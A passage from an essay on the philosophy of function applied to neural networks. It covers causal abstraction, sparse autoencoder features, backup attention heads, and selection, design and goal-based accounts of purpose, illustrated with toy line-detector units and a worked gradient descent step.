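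Researchers can approach such questions with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings.

Researchers write down an algorithm with a few intermediate quantities and match each quantity to a part of the network. They then change a quantity in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network. If the two always give the same answer, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but describes the causes correctly. Researchers often make the change with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the algorithm predicts the result. If the answers match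 only some of the time, the proportion of matches measures how well the algorithm approximates the network.

Such a test can distinguish the two accounts of H. Suppose we show the network the dim column, so that V is 2, but set H to 0, its value when all nine pixels are fully lit. The network compares 0 with 2 and outputs "vertical". If we make the same swap in the procedure that adds up light, the row sum from the fully lit image is 3 and the sum for the dim column is 1, so the procedure outputs "horizontal". H therefore doesn't stand for the amount of light in the row, even though the two procedures agree on every image when nobody intervenes.

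This result depends on having matched the row sum to H alone. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that almost any algorithm fits almost any network, including networks with random weights, if researchers may match a quantity to any pattern in the network's activity, using a rule as complicated as they like.

The rough reason is that a complicated enough rule can identify the image from the pattern of activity, as long as different images produce different patterns. The rule can then run the algorithm on the image itself, so that the result looks like something the network computed. It can also choose, for each intervention, whichever pattern makes the network give the required answer. The probe that found lines in raw pixels had the same fault.

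Limits on the matching make the test somewhat informative again. One possible limit is to match each quantity to a separate group of units, but this is often too strict because many features are spread over overlapping groups. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to cover such features, including those found by methods that search for directions in a layer's activity. A position along a direction is only a weighted sum of the units' activities, so the matching rule is much less able to perform the algorithm's computation itself. Searching for directions assumes that networks store information in this simple form, so a researcher who relies on it will miss anything stored differently. Comparison with an untrained network is also useful. If the same matching procedure works as well on a network with random weights, its success doesn't show that training produced the algorithm.

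Cummins's standards for a good analysis support the same conclusion. If the rule has to identify the image and run the whole algorithm, the "part" it picks out is no simpler than the capacity it was supposed to explain.

Some of the remaining variety is harmless. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that a network need not have one true decomposition, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the only real one. It recommends judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good defence of descriptions that differ only in detail, such as "it sorts lines" and "it compares two totals". But it doesn't justify keeping both accounts of H, because they predict different answers after the same swap.

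### Features that change with the random seed

The parts themselves can also depend on the method used to find them. A sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to find additional curve detectors, is a small network that researchers train from random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several of them on the same layer of the same language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. If the layer had a single set of features, one would expect all the autoencoders to find roughly that set.

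Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it in the layer's activity and another for writing it back, and they paired the features separately for each set. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

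Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many, but not all, of the unshared features were hard to describe. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two features was only 0.10. However, both autoencoders had a feature for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes".

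The language model never changed in these experiments, so the results don't show that its own workings vary from run to run. The 30 per cent figure also depends on the setup. Smaller autoencoders shared a larger proportion of their features, as did those that trained for longer and those with an older design, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

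A feature found with only one autoencoder seed can still have a contribution function. Researchers can remove it and see what the model does worse, and the result is a fact about the model whichever autoencoder they used to find the feature. But they should be more careful with claims about how many features a model has, or that it has no feature for some property, because using another seed might lead to a different conclusion.

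### Parts that removal can miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes cases where ablation and patching can mislead researchers about what a part contributes. In one standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if no boulder had come. A cause can therefore affect one step in a chain without changing the final outcome.

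Mueller found a similar gap in a circuit from Pythia 70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists. The original search kept only features that affected the model's final answer. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but none of the features that feed into it. When Mueller searched instead for whatever affected this feature's activity, the missing steps appeared. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, later ones detect sequences of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences. Cummins's definition can assign functions to these parts too, because it lets us analyse a part's capacity in the same way as the whole system's. The number detectors have a function relative to the feature they help to produce, just as heart muscle has one relative to the heart.

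GPT-2 small, another language model, is a harder case. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", where the expected next word is "Anna", the indirect object. Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers remove these heads, others that had contributed little take over. Researchers call these replacements backup heads, and sometimes call such effects self-repair.

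Mueller compares the main and backup heads to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Removing one head at a time reveals the main heads but misses the backups. To find the backups, researchers have to remove the main heads and then repeat the search.

Kadem and Zheng warned that if both rocks hit at once, removing one at a time identifies neither as a cause. H and V behave this way on bright lines. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case in a large language model, where parallel causes generally add up, so each has some measurable effect.

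Unlike a spare kidney, which cleans the blood all the time, a backup head does not always copy names. Copying names could still be its function on Cummins's account, which requires only that a part be able to do something. Whether it is depends on the capacity we want to explain. We may not need to mention the backup heads to explain how the intact model completes these sentences, but we do need them to explain how it still completes them after losing its main heads.

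GPT-2 loses attention heads only when researchers remove them, so it would be strange if it contained parts whose purpose was to compensate for the removal. Perhaps the main heads are inactive on some ordinary sentences, and the backup heads do the copying there. Mueller recommends using more varied inputs and activating parts where they are normally inactive, both of which could help test this. The takeover might instead be a side effect of how later heads respond when an earlier signal disappears. The word "backup" suggests something like an emergency generator, installed because somebody expected power cuts. An experiment on the finished model can show that a head takes over, but not that it is there for that reason.

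### Broken parts

If the emergency generator doesn't start during a power cut, it has failed. Cummins's definition doesn't let us say the same of a unit in a network, because a part's function can only be something the part is able to do. Suppose a memory fault changes H's three middle weights from 2 to 0. H's total is now 0 for a bright row, the same as V's, and −2 for a bright column, so the network classifies both lines as vertical. Most people would say that H is a broken line detector, but by Cummins's definition it is no longer a line detector. It even contributes perfectly well to the network's new capacity to classify every bright line as vertical.

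Craver could answer that H has failed by the standard of whoever wants the network to sort lines. But that standard comes from the observer, and an observer with other interests could call the same change an improvement. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis is mainly meant to explain what a system can do now, but objects to his dismissing history altogether. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work also rely on a notion of normal, proper function, which Cummins's original definition doesn't capture. If H is defective regardless of what anyone now wants from it, something must have made detecting lines its job before the weights changed.

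## Whether a purpose needs a designer

The most familiar way for a part to have a job before it breaks is for somebody to have given it one. A clockmaker fits a spring to drive the hands, and if the spring snaps, it has failed at the job he gave it. If every purpose comes about like this, a short argument leads from any part with a purpose to somebody who intended it:

1. The part has a purpose.
2. Purposes come only from minds that intend them.
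3. So some mind intended the part to have this purpose.

People have mostly applied the argument to living things, whose origins nobody watched, and concluded that God designed them. We can observe how a network is trained, so we can check whether anyone designed its parts. Training produced the line unit's nine weights, and nobody meant them to detect lines. Unless the engineers' general aims somehow cover the unit, it either has no purpose or has one that no mind intended.

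### Watches and refrigerators

William Paley gave the best-known version of the argument from design in *Natural Theology* (1802). In a passage reproduced in *The Argument from Design*, he says that a stone might always have lain where it is, but that a watch's parts are "framed and put together for a purpose". He concludes that the watch had a maker who "comprehended its construction, and designed its use". The National Center for Science Education's *William Paley, 1743-1805* (2009) quotes a version from 45 BCE, in which Cicero argued that a sundial or water clock tells the time by design, and asked how anyone could then think the universe has no purpose.

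Paley argued that a watch must have had a maker who comprehended its construction and designed its use. The people who built InceptionV1 designed its use but did not comprehend its construction, yet the weights of its curve detectors look as carefully arranged as the wheels of a watch. Paley also considered a watch that could make other watches, and thought it would increase our admiration for the first watchmaker. But that watchmaker would already have had the plan that the watch repeats, while the people who devised gradient descent had no plan for a curve detector.

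Alvin Plantinga's version of the design argument, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), rests on the idea of proper function rather than on how intricate a thing looks. In Graham's reconstruction, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, Plantinga starts from the premise that we are right to say that some eyes work properly and others are damaged. He then argues that nobody has explained what makes such statements true without mentioning a designer. He adds that a designer makes the explanation easy, because a thing works properly when it works the way its designer intended. Plantinga concludes that anyone who believes in proper function has a powerful argument for God.

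This account explains well what a designer contributes to a device, whatever one thinks of that conclusion. The designer wants a certain effect, which is the device's purpose, and has a plan for producing it in certain circumstances. Effects that nobody wanted, like the noise a watch makes, are side effects. A device can also work as planned and still not achieve its purpose. Plantinga imagines trying to build a refrigerator that stays at 33°F, but designing it so badly that its temperature varies between 70 and 85 even when it works exactly as designed.

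An engineer could make the same kind of mistake with the line unit. Suppose she wants a unit that responds to horizontal lines but ignores overall brightness, and she sets the three middle weights to 3 instead of 2. A lit middle row now gives 9, but a fully lit image gives 9 − 6 = 3 instead of 0. The unit computes what she typed, but it still responds to overall brightness, which she didn't want. People can intend a part to do something that it can't do, and Cummins's definition can't account for this kind of failure.

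### Functions that observers assign

John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), also ties functions to minds, but he allows that people can give an object a function after it already exists. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an essay on his view, quotes him as saying that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". A piece of metal is a screwdriver because people make it or use it to turn screws, not because of its physics alone. On this view, the stone that fell from a ruin and later served as a sundial acquired a function, although nobody had put it there.

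Searle applies this to hearts as well. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we value life and health. If people valued thumping noises above all else, they would say its function was to thump. The heart's effects are facts of nature, but calling one of them its function adds somebody's values. The line unit would get its function in the same way, from a researcher or user who cares whether the network can find lines. This is close to Craver's view that an observer decides which capacity matters.

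*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* objects that, for artifacts, Searle's claim is "either false or trivial". A screwdriver's designer shapes it on purpose, and its user intends the screw to come out. These are facts about what people did and wanted, and a later observer can be wrong about them. The objection is fair for the hand-set line unit, whose engineer had a definite intention. It doesn't apply to the learned unit, because nobody had such an intention for an observer to be wrong about.

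### Selection in place of a mind

Larry Wright (1973), Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) argue that purposes can come from the right kind of history as well as from minds.

Wright wanted a single formula for the functions of artifacts and organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his 1976 version: X has the function Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Kidneys, for instance, remove waste, and animals have kidneys because kidneys remove waste.

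Wright's account counts too many effects as purposes. If a man grips an electrified pole, the current can prevent him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he is still gripping the pole because it does, but nobody would say that the grip is *for* letting the current through. Wright conceded the point and later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way. His first condition is also a problem for broken parts, since a kidney that has stopped working no longer removes waste, even though removing waste is still its purpose.

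Later definitions avoid both problems by looking at a part's predecessors and by naming selection as the process that matters. Neander's definition is for physiology. She says a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Graham gives a more general definition, which mentions neither genes nor organisms. A part of type T has the function F if and only if:

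1. the part is a copy of earlier items of type T;
2. those earlier items did F;
3. selection favoured T because they did F;
4. this selection happened recently.

Graham illustrates selection with a population of green and brown beetles living among leaves. Birds find the brown ones more easily, so more of the green ones live to breed, and their offspring inherit the colour. Green spreads because it hides the beetles, so hiding them is its function, even though no bird wanted them to be harder to find.

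Godfrey-Smith (1994) added the condition about recent selection to exclude functions that a part has lost. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but nobody thinks the flippers are for flying. Selection can continue after a trait has spread to the whole population, by weeding out harmful mutations.

### Pumping and thumping

For Cummins, the heart's pumping differed from its thump in being part of a more interesting explanation. Under Graham's definition, the difference is historical. Our hearts are copies, over many generations, of our ancestors' hearts, which both pumped and thumped, so the two effects meet the first two conditions equally and differ only on the third. An ancestor with a silent heart that pumped well would have lived as long as anyone else, but one whose heart thumped without moving any blood would have died. Selection therefore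 favoured hearts because they pumped, and preserved the thump only because hearts that pump happen to make a noise. Philosophers call this selection *of* noisy hearts and selection *for* pumping.

None of the four conditions depends on what a particular heart can do now, so a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its predecessors pumped and selection favoured them for it. Selected functions therefore account for malfunction better than contribution functions do. If the line unit has a selected function, it is still a line detector after the memory fault, though a broken one, whatever anyone now wants from the network.

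The condition about copying is hard to apply to neural networks, because training changes the weights of one network and doesn't produce new networks by copying old ones. But some defenders of selected functions drop this condition. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes a broader theory by Justin Garson, in which a process can create functions by keeping some items and eliminating others, as the developing brain does with connections between nerve cells. This leaves open whether gradient descent works like that.

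### When selection favours damage

Plantinga thinks selection would sometimes give a part the wrong purpose. He imagines a dictator like Hitler whose scientists cause a mutation in some of his victims. Those born with it see little except a uniform green and feel severe pain when they open their eyes. In each generation, the dictator's henchmen kill the people in the group who lack the mutation before they can have children. The damaged eyes spread because they keep their owners alive, so they seem to meet the conditions for a selected function. Plantinga finds it absurd to conclude that the eyes are *for* producing pain, or that doctors who tried to repair them would be interfering with their proper function.

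Graham doubts that people in this condition would survive and raise children for many generations. His more important reply is that the dictator designed the damage, so on Plantinga's own account the eyes have a new purpose, just as a refrigerator does if its owner rewires it to warm food. The example is therefore as much a problem for purposes from designers as for purposes from selection.

He then changes the story so that nobody designs anything. A burst of radiation causes the mutation, and the henchmen spare the children who have it because they enjoy watching them suffer. On the selection account, the first of these children have defective eyes because their eyes can't do what human eyes were selected for. After many generations, the eyes may acquire a new function that conflicts with the old one. Graham asks why this should be any stranger than a designer giving a device a new purpose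 that conflicts with its old one.

This is a good reply, but accepting it means no longer thinking of a part's purpose as something good for its owner. That may be easier for networks than for eyes. The snow unit that helps to mislabel dogs could have a real purpose that every engineer on the project would want to get rid of.

### Goals and upkeep

Other philosophers agree that a purpose needs no designer but deny that it needs a history of selection. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a sugar its ancestors couldn't use, then on the selection account the new trait has no function until selection has acted on it. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini find this implausible, because the trait already helps the bacterium survive. They define a function as a regular contribution to one of an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

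The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. In one example, a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved the person's life, but that isn't its purpose, because headaches don't regularly save people from bombs.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, argue that the account fails because it ignores selection. If pneumonia stopped most people's lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs would no longer make a regular contribution, and supplying oxygen would seem to stop being their function. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, reply that a part's function is what it does when it does contribute. They also suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. Hundertmark answers in a comment that this makes selection inescapable. He also worries that the definition now covers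 too much, because a womb that released eggs would be useful to its owner, but releasing eggs isn't a function of wombs.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) tie functions to self-maintenance instead. As Dong and Piccinini summarise the account, a part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, supplies the body with oxygen and nutrients, and the body keeps the heart alive.

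By this standard, the parts of a neural network have no purposes of their own. The line unit does nothing to preserve its weights, which would last just as well on a disk that nobody read. The classifier's usefulness gives a company a reason to pay to keep it running, but the company maintains the classifier, just as people maintain a useful saw by oiling it.

The goal-contribution account is less strict. A network doesn't grow or struggle to survive, so its parts can't contribute to those goals. For artifacts, however, Dong and Piccinini count regular contributions to the users' goals as functions, whether someone designed the artifact, copied it or made it by accident. If people use a network to sort photographs and the line unit regularly helps, the unit has a function, even though the goals belong to the people.

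García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that selection can't create functions. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. An organism has to pump blood before selection can favour the way it does so. The simple eyes that came before ours were useful, although better ones later replaced them. In their view, selection therefore presupposes functions, and anyone who explains a function by earlier selection still has to explain the earlier function that was selected. They would define functions by the work an organism does, from moment to moment, against its constant tendency to break down. For example, they would compare the work a mammal does to keep warm with the rate at which its skin loses heat.

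They are right that selection does not pump blood, but explaining functions by selection leads to a regress only if the effect that selection favoured was already a function. Graham's definition requires that earlier hearts pumped blood, but not that pumping was already their function. Hundertmark makes a similar point against the goal-contribution account. He grants that parts have useful effects before selection acts on them, but says one can still deny that these effects are functions.

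William Harvey worked out the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. He could have done so without knowing what makes it a function, just as people could recognise water long before anyone knew what it was made of. This answers a common objection, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon also repeat, that if function depends on natural selection, Harvey seems to have been lucky to get it right. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they usually name a unit's function without having studied how training produced it. They may often be right, though finding a useful effect is easier than finding out why a part is there.

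### What the engineers intended

We can usually trace the purpose of an artifact's part to what its maker intended. A watchmaker intends the watch to tell the time and each wheel to help in a certain way. But the engineers who train a network intend only that it perform its task. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, networks often solve problems with concepts that aren't obvious to people, so the engineers could hardly have intended every part.

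Millikan's theory allows a mechanism to have a purpose that nobody foresaw. Roloff explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The mechanism that rearranges the pigment in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. While the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism's function is to turn the skin green. If the chameleon sits on something whose colour none of its ancestors ever met, the mechanism's function is to produce that colour, even though selection never favoured that particular effect.

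The product of such a mechanism can inherit a function too. A bee that has found nectar does a dance that directs other bees to it. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the function of sending them southeast, even if no earlier bee has danced for that spot. The dance inherits this function from the mechanism that produced it, because the mechanism sends bees to the nectar by producing a dance.

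Millikan developed this idea for the products of evolution, but it can be adapted to training. Engineers use gradient descent to produce whatever weights give a low loss on their data, much as the chameleon's skin takes on whatever colour matches its background. If the data are photographs full of edges, some of those weights may form line detectors. The line unit would then inherit the purpose of helping to label photographs, and arguably of doing so by detecting lines, even though nobody thought about lines.

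Real networks don't always learn what their engineers intended. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources as the training data, but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. They were relying partly on details unrelated to the disease, such as the markers that show which side of the body is which. These details helped predict the diagnosis because the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. A rule like this, which works on the training data but not in the cases people care about, is called a shortcut.

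A 3×3 example shows why training doesn't rule out shortcuts. Suppose the top left pixel is lit in every training image of a horizontal line and in no training image of a vertical line. Unit C has a weight of 1 for that pixel and 0 for all the others. Unit H is the usual line unit. A network that uses only one of these units answers "horizontal" if that unit's total is above 0.5.

| Image | C | H |
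|---|---|---|
| Training: middle row, corner lit | 1 | 5 |
| Training: middle column, corner dark | 0 | 0 |
| New: middle row, corner dark | 0 | 6 |
| New: middle column, corner lit | 1 | −1 |

Both units get the training images right, so counting errors on those images gives no reason to prefer H. H also gets both new images right, while C gets both wrong.

The purpose C inherits from the engineers depends on how we describe their aim. If they wanted few errors on the training images, C does its job perfectly. If they wanted to sort lines wherever they appear, C's job is to help sort lines, and it does that badly, like Plantinga's refrigerator. People who train a network on X-rays plainly want a diagnosis, but they give the training procedure a loss and a set of images, and both descriptions fit something they wanted.

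Neither description implies that anyone wanted C to respond to the corner. The intention account can explain why the network has failed its users, but it gives C no purpose that matches what C detects. On the selection account, C's purpose could be to detect the lit corner, if training kept C for that reason.

### Three identical networks

Engineers can also specify the parts of a network in advance. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The program might count how often each word occurs in a sentence. Tracr works out all the weights, but each component is there to carry out a step that the programmer wrote. The component therefore inherits a much more specific purpose than the general aim of keeping the loss low.

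We can imagine three copies of the small classifier with the units H and V, which compares the middle row of an image with the middle column. An engineer wrote the first as a program and used a tool like Tracr to produce its weights. Gradient descent produced the second. Somebody picked each of the third's eighteen weights at random from −1, 0, 1 and 2, and happened to get the same ones. The chance of this is 1 in 4¹⁸, or about 1 in 69 billion. For a network with millions of weights, we could never expect to see such a match.

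Philosophers discuss the same kind of coincidence in people. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson argues that it can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it can't mean what he means by the word "house", because it never learned the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain thoughts by selected functions tend to agree that exact physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts are about.

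Swampman's heart pumps blood just as well as Davidson's did, but it isn't a copy of any earlier heart, and selection played no part in producing it, so it has no function on the selection account. The table applies the accounts to unit H in the three networks.

| What gives H a purpose | Written | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a capacity (Cummins) | helping to sort lines | the same | the same |
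| Selection (Millikan, Neander) | none, unless selection also shaped it | helping to sort lines, if training selected it for that | none |
| A maker's intention (Plantinga) | carrying out the step the engineer wrote | at most a share in the engineers' general aim | none |
| An observer's assignment (Searle) | whatever observers assign | the same | the same |
| Users' goals (Dong and Piccinini) | helping to sort lines, once people use it | the same | the same |
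| Self-maintenance (Mossio and colleagues) | none | none | none |

Graham accepts both intelligent design and selection as sources of purpose. On his view, the written unit could have a purpose because an engineer designed it, and the trained unit could have one through selection, if training counts as selection. The random unit would have no purpose, because it was neither designed nor selected.

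Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman's heart has no function, since he would need a doctor as urgently as anyone else if it stopped. Defenders of selected functions can reply that they aren't trying to capture everything we mean by "function". Graham says that his definition describes one source of purposes, not the word's ordinary meaning. This makes their position more consistent, but it also means that they can't dismiss other uses of the word as mistakes. A doctor who wants to keep Swampman alive needs to know what his heart does for him, regardless of its history.

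The conclusion seems less strange for the random network. Nothing H does, including detecting lines, explains why it is there. The random draw that produced H could just as easily have produced a unit that detected nothing.

Even so, copies of the random network could acquire selected functions. Graham allows this for artifacts, such as a belt buckle that a factory keeps producing because it holds trousers up at a reasonable price. Suppose a company discovers that the random network sorts lines and copies it onto a million phones. Later copies exist because earlier ones sorted lines, and H helped them do it. H in the millionth phone might then have a purpose that the original H lacks, although their weights are identical.

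Something similar happens when engineers train several networks, keep the best one and copy it. But this favours line detectors only if some of the discarded networks lacked them or had worse ones. Nearly all image networks develop these detectors in their first layer, so choosing among finished networks might explain why a phone contains one network rather than another, but not why that network contains H. To explain that, we have to look at how its weights changed during training.

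## Whether gradient descent selects parts for what they do

On the selection account, the learned line unit has a purpose if training kept it for its response to lines. There is a short argument that training gives functions to many parts of a network in this way:

1. If a selection process kept a part because of one of its effects, that effect is the part's function.
2. Gradient descent keeps weights because of their effect on the loss.
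3. So the parts that these weights make up have selected functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend a version of this argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which examines whether language models represent the world. On some theories, a state can represent something only if it has a function that came from selection. They argue that training meets this condition because weights that reduce the error tend to last, just as traits that help an organism breed tend to last. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and to judge it we need to see what training does to a single unit.

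### One training step

Suppose a network has only one unit, which adds up its nine weighted pixels and passes on the total, *h*, whether it is positive or negative. The network's answer is *y* = *vh*, where *v* is the unit's outgoing weight. Training uses two images. The answer should be 1 for a lit middle row and 0 for a lit middle column. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

For each incoming weight *w*, we have to work out how the loss would change if *w* rose slightly. Raising *w* raises *h* in proportion to the brightness of the pixel, *x*. Raising *h* changes the answer in proportion to *v*. Changing the answer changes the loss in proportion to the error, *y* − *t*, where *t* is the correct answer. By the chain rule of calculus, we multiply these effects together:

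gradient for *w* = (*y* − *t*) × *v* × *x*

We add up the results for both images, multiply by the step size, and subtract the total from the old weight.

The factor *v* makes training look like selection. If *v* is zero, the unit has no influence on the answer, and its incoming weights don't change, however well it detects lines. In a deeper network, a sum over all the routes from the unit to the answer replaces *v*. In both cases, the change in a unit's incoming weights depends on how the unit's output affects the network's answer.

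Suppose all nine weights start at 0.1, *v* starts at 0.5 and the step size is 1. Each image lights three pixels, so *h* is 0.3 and the answer is 0.15 for both. The error is −0.85 for the row and 0.15 for the column. The table shows how much each image adds to each weight.

| Pixels | From the row | From the column | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the middle row | +0.425 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Ends of the middle column | 0 | −0.075 | 0.025 |
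| Centre | +0.425 | −0.075 | 0.45 |
| Four corners | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gradient for *v* is the error times *h*, again summed over both images. It is −0.21, so *v* rises to 0.71. The unit's response to the row rises from 0.3 to 1.5, and its response to the column rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The loss falls from 0.3725 to about 0.065.

Before this step, the unit responded equally to the two images. It now responds three times as strongly to the row because the answer to the row was too low and a stronger response would raise it. So the second premise looks right for the weights on the row.

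### Leftovers and passengers

The corner weights are different. Neither image lights a corner, so *x* is zero there and the gradient is zero too. If we train the network with much smaller steps until it gets both answers right, the weights end up close to these, with an outgoing weight of about 0.85:

```
0.10  -0.12   0.10
0.47   0.24   0.47
0.10  -0.12   0.10
```

The corner weights are still at 0.1. They do affect the output, since an image with only its four corners lit would now produce an answer of about 0.34. But this effect never changed the loss during training, so it can't explain why the weights are there; they are left over from the starting values.

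Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 1 per cent a step, a corner weight falls from 0.1 to 0.037 after a hundred steps and to less than 0.001 after five hundred. The weights on the row shrink too, but this makes the answer to the row drop below 1, and the gradient from that error pushes them back up. Under weight decay, a weight can stay large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. A large weight is therefore better evidence of selection in a network trained with weight decay than in one trained without it.

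An effect can also merely accompany one that training favoured. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to illustrate the difference between selection *for* and selection *of*. The toy holds balls of several sizes, each size in its own colour, above a series of discs with smaller and smaller holes. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the holes block balls by size, regardless of colour.

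In the training step, the counterpart of the green colour is the unit's stronger response to the column. This response rose from 0.3 to 0.5, although the right answer for the column was 0. The column image by itself would have lowered it by 0.225, or 0.075 for each of its three pixels. But the row image raised the weight on the centre pixel, which the column shares, by 0.425. The stronger response to the column was therefore a side effect of the row image's change to that weight.

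We can be sure of this because the gradient is a sum over images, so we can calculate each image's share. Biologists rarely have evidence this good about a trait's history. The method can't separate two properties that occur together in every training image, but it shows that the distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" applies to training as it does to the evolution of hearts.

### Retention without copying

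Weights have no offspring, so if functions require copying, as they do on Graham's definition and Millikan's, the argument fails at the first premise.

Justin Garson thinks the copying requirement is arbitrary. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention" within a biological population. Retention is differential if one thing lasts longer than another because of what it does. His main example is the synapse, the connection through which one nerve cell acts on another. Synapses don't reproduce, but some persist while others disappear.

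The classic evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which Hubel and Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had stayed in use. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because kittens raised in the dark, which had used neither eye, kept roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both. The deprived eye's connections evidently lost out because the other eye's were active. Antonini and Stryker (1993) later found that nerve fibres carrying signals from a deprived eye become shorter and less branched within a week.

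In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Garson gives three reasons for explaining functions by selection. Doing so distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses. It makes a trait's function part of the explanation of why the trait exists. It also allows a trait to have a function that it can't perform. Garson argues that these reasons apply equally to parts that are retained without being copied, so someone who accepts selected functions because of them has no good reason to require copying. For example, if a synapse persisted because it carried useful signals, then carrying them helps explain why it is there, and it can keep that function even if it later fails to carry them.

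On Millikan's account, a new brain structure can also get its function from the mechanism that produced it, as a chameleon's colours do. Garson accepts such inherited functions but thinks they are often hard to identify. For example, one region of the brain responds to written words, and writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped a region for it. If the region inherits its function, it could do so from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking whatever goes together in the environment. If we appeal to selection among synapses, we can instead ask what the region's synapses did that made them last. This approach would have the same advantage for networks, where an inherited function depends on how we describe the engineers' aim.

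Not all biologists count retention as evolution. Fernando and colleagues (2012) call most theories of selection in the brain "selectionist but not truly Darwinian", because nothing in them passes information on to copies. Garson leaves open whether selection among synapses is a kind of natural selection and claims only that it can create functions, so he needn't disagree. His theory is about biological function, not artifacts, so applying it to trained networks goes further than he does. But his three reasons don't depend on the part being alive, so if they justify giving a function to a synapse, they would also justify giving one to a weight that training retained in the same way.

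### Whether weights have rivals

It is less clear that training retains weights in the same way. Selection usually favours one thing over another, as when green beetles outlast brown ones, but a network has only one set of weights at a time.

Garson needs some such condition because his theory would otherwise assign functions to too many things. Kingsbury (2008) imagines rocks of varying hardness on a beach. The soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain, so hardness explains which rocks last, but nobody would say that a rock's hardness has a function. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), he takes a population to be a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. The rocks don't meet this definition because a hard rock would last just as long if the soft ones weren't there.

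Garson admits that this answer excludes some cases that biologists would normally call natural selection. If two strains of bacteria share a test tube with unlimited food and one divides faster, the strains don't affect each other, so by his definition they aren't one population. Several critics object to his appeal to populations, and Garson now thinks that his earlier way of putting it created new problems. We can still apply his definition to networks by asking whether a weight's prospects depend on the other weights.

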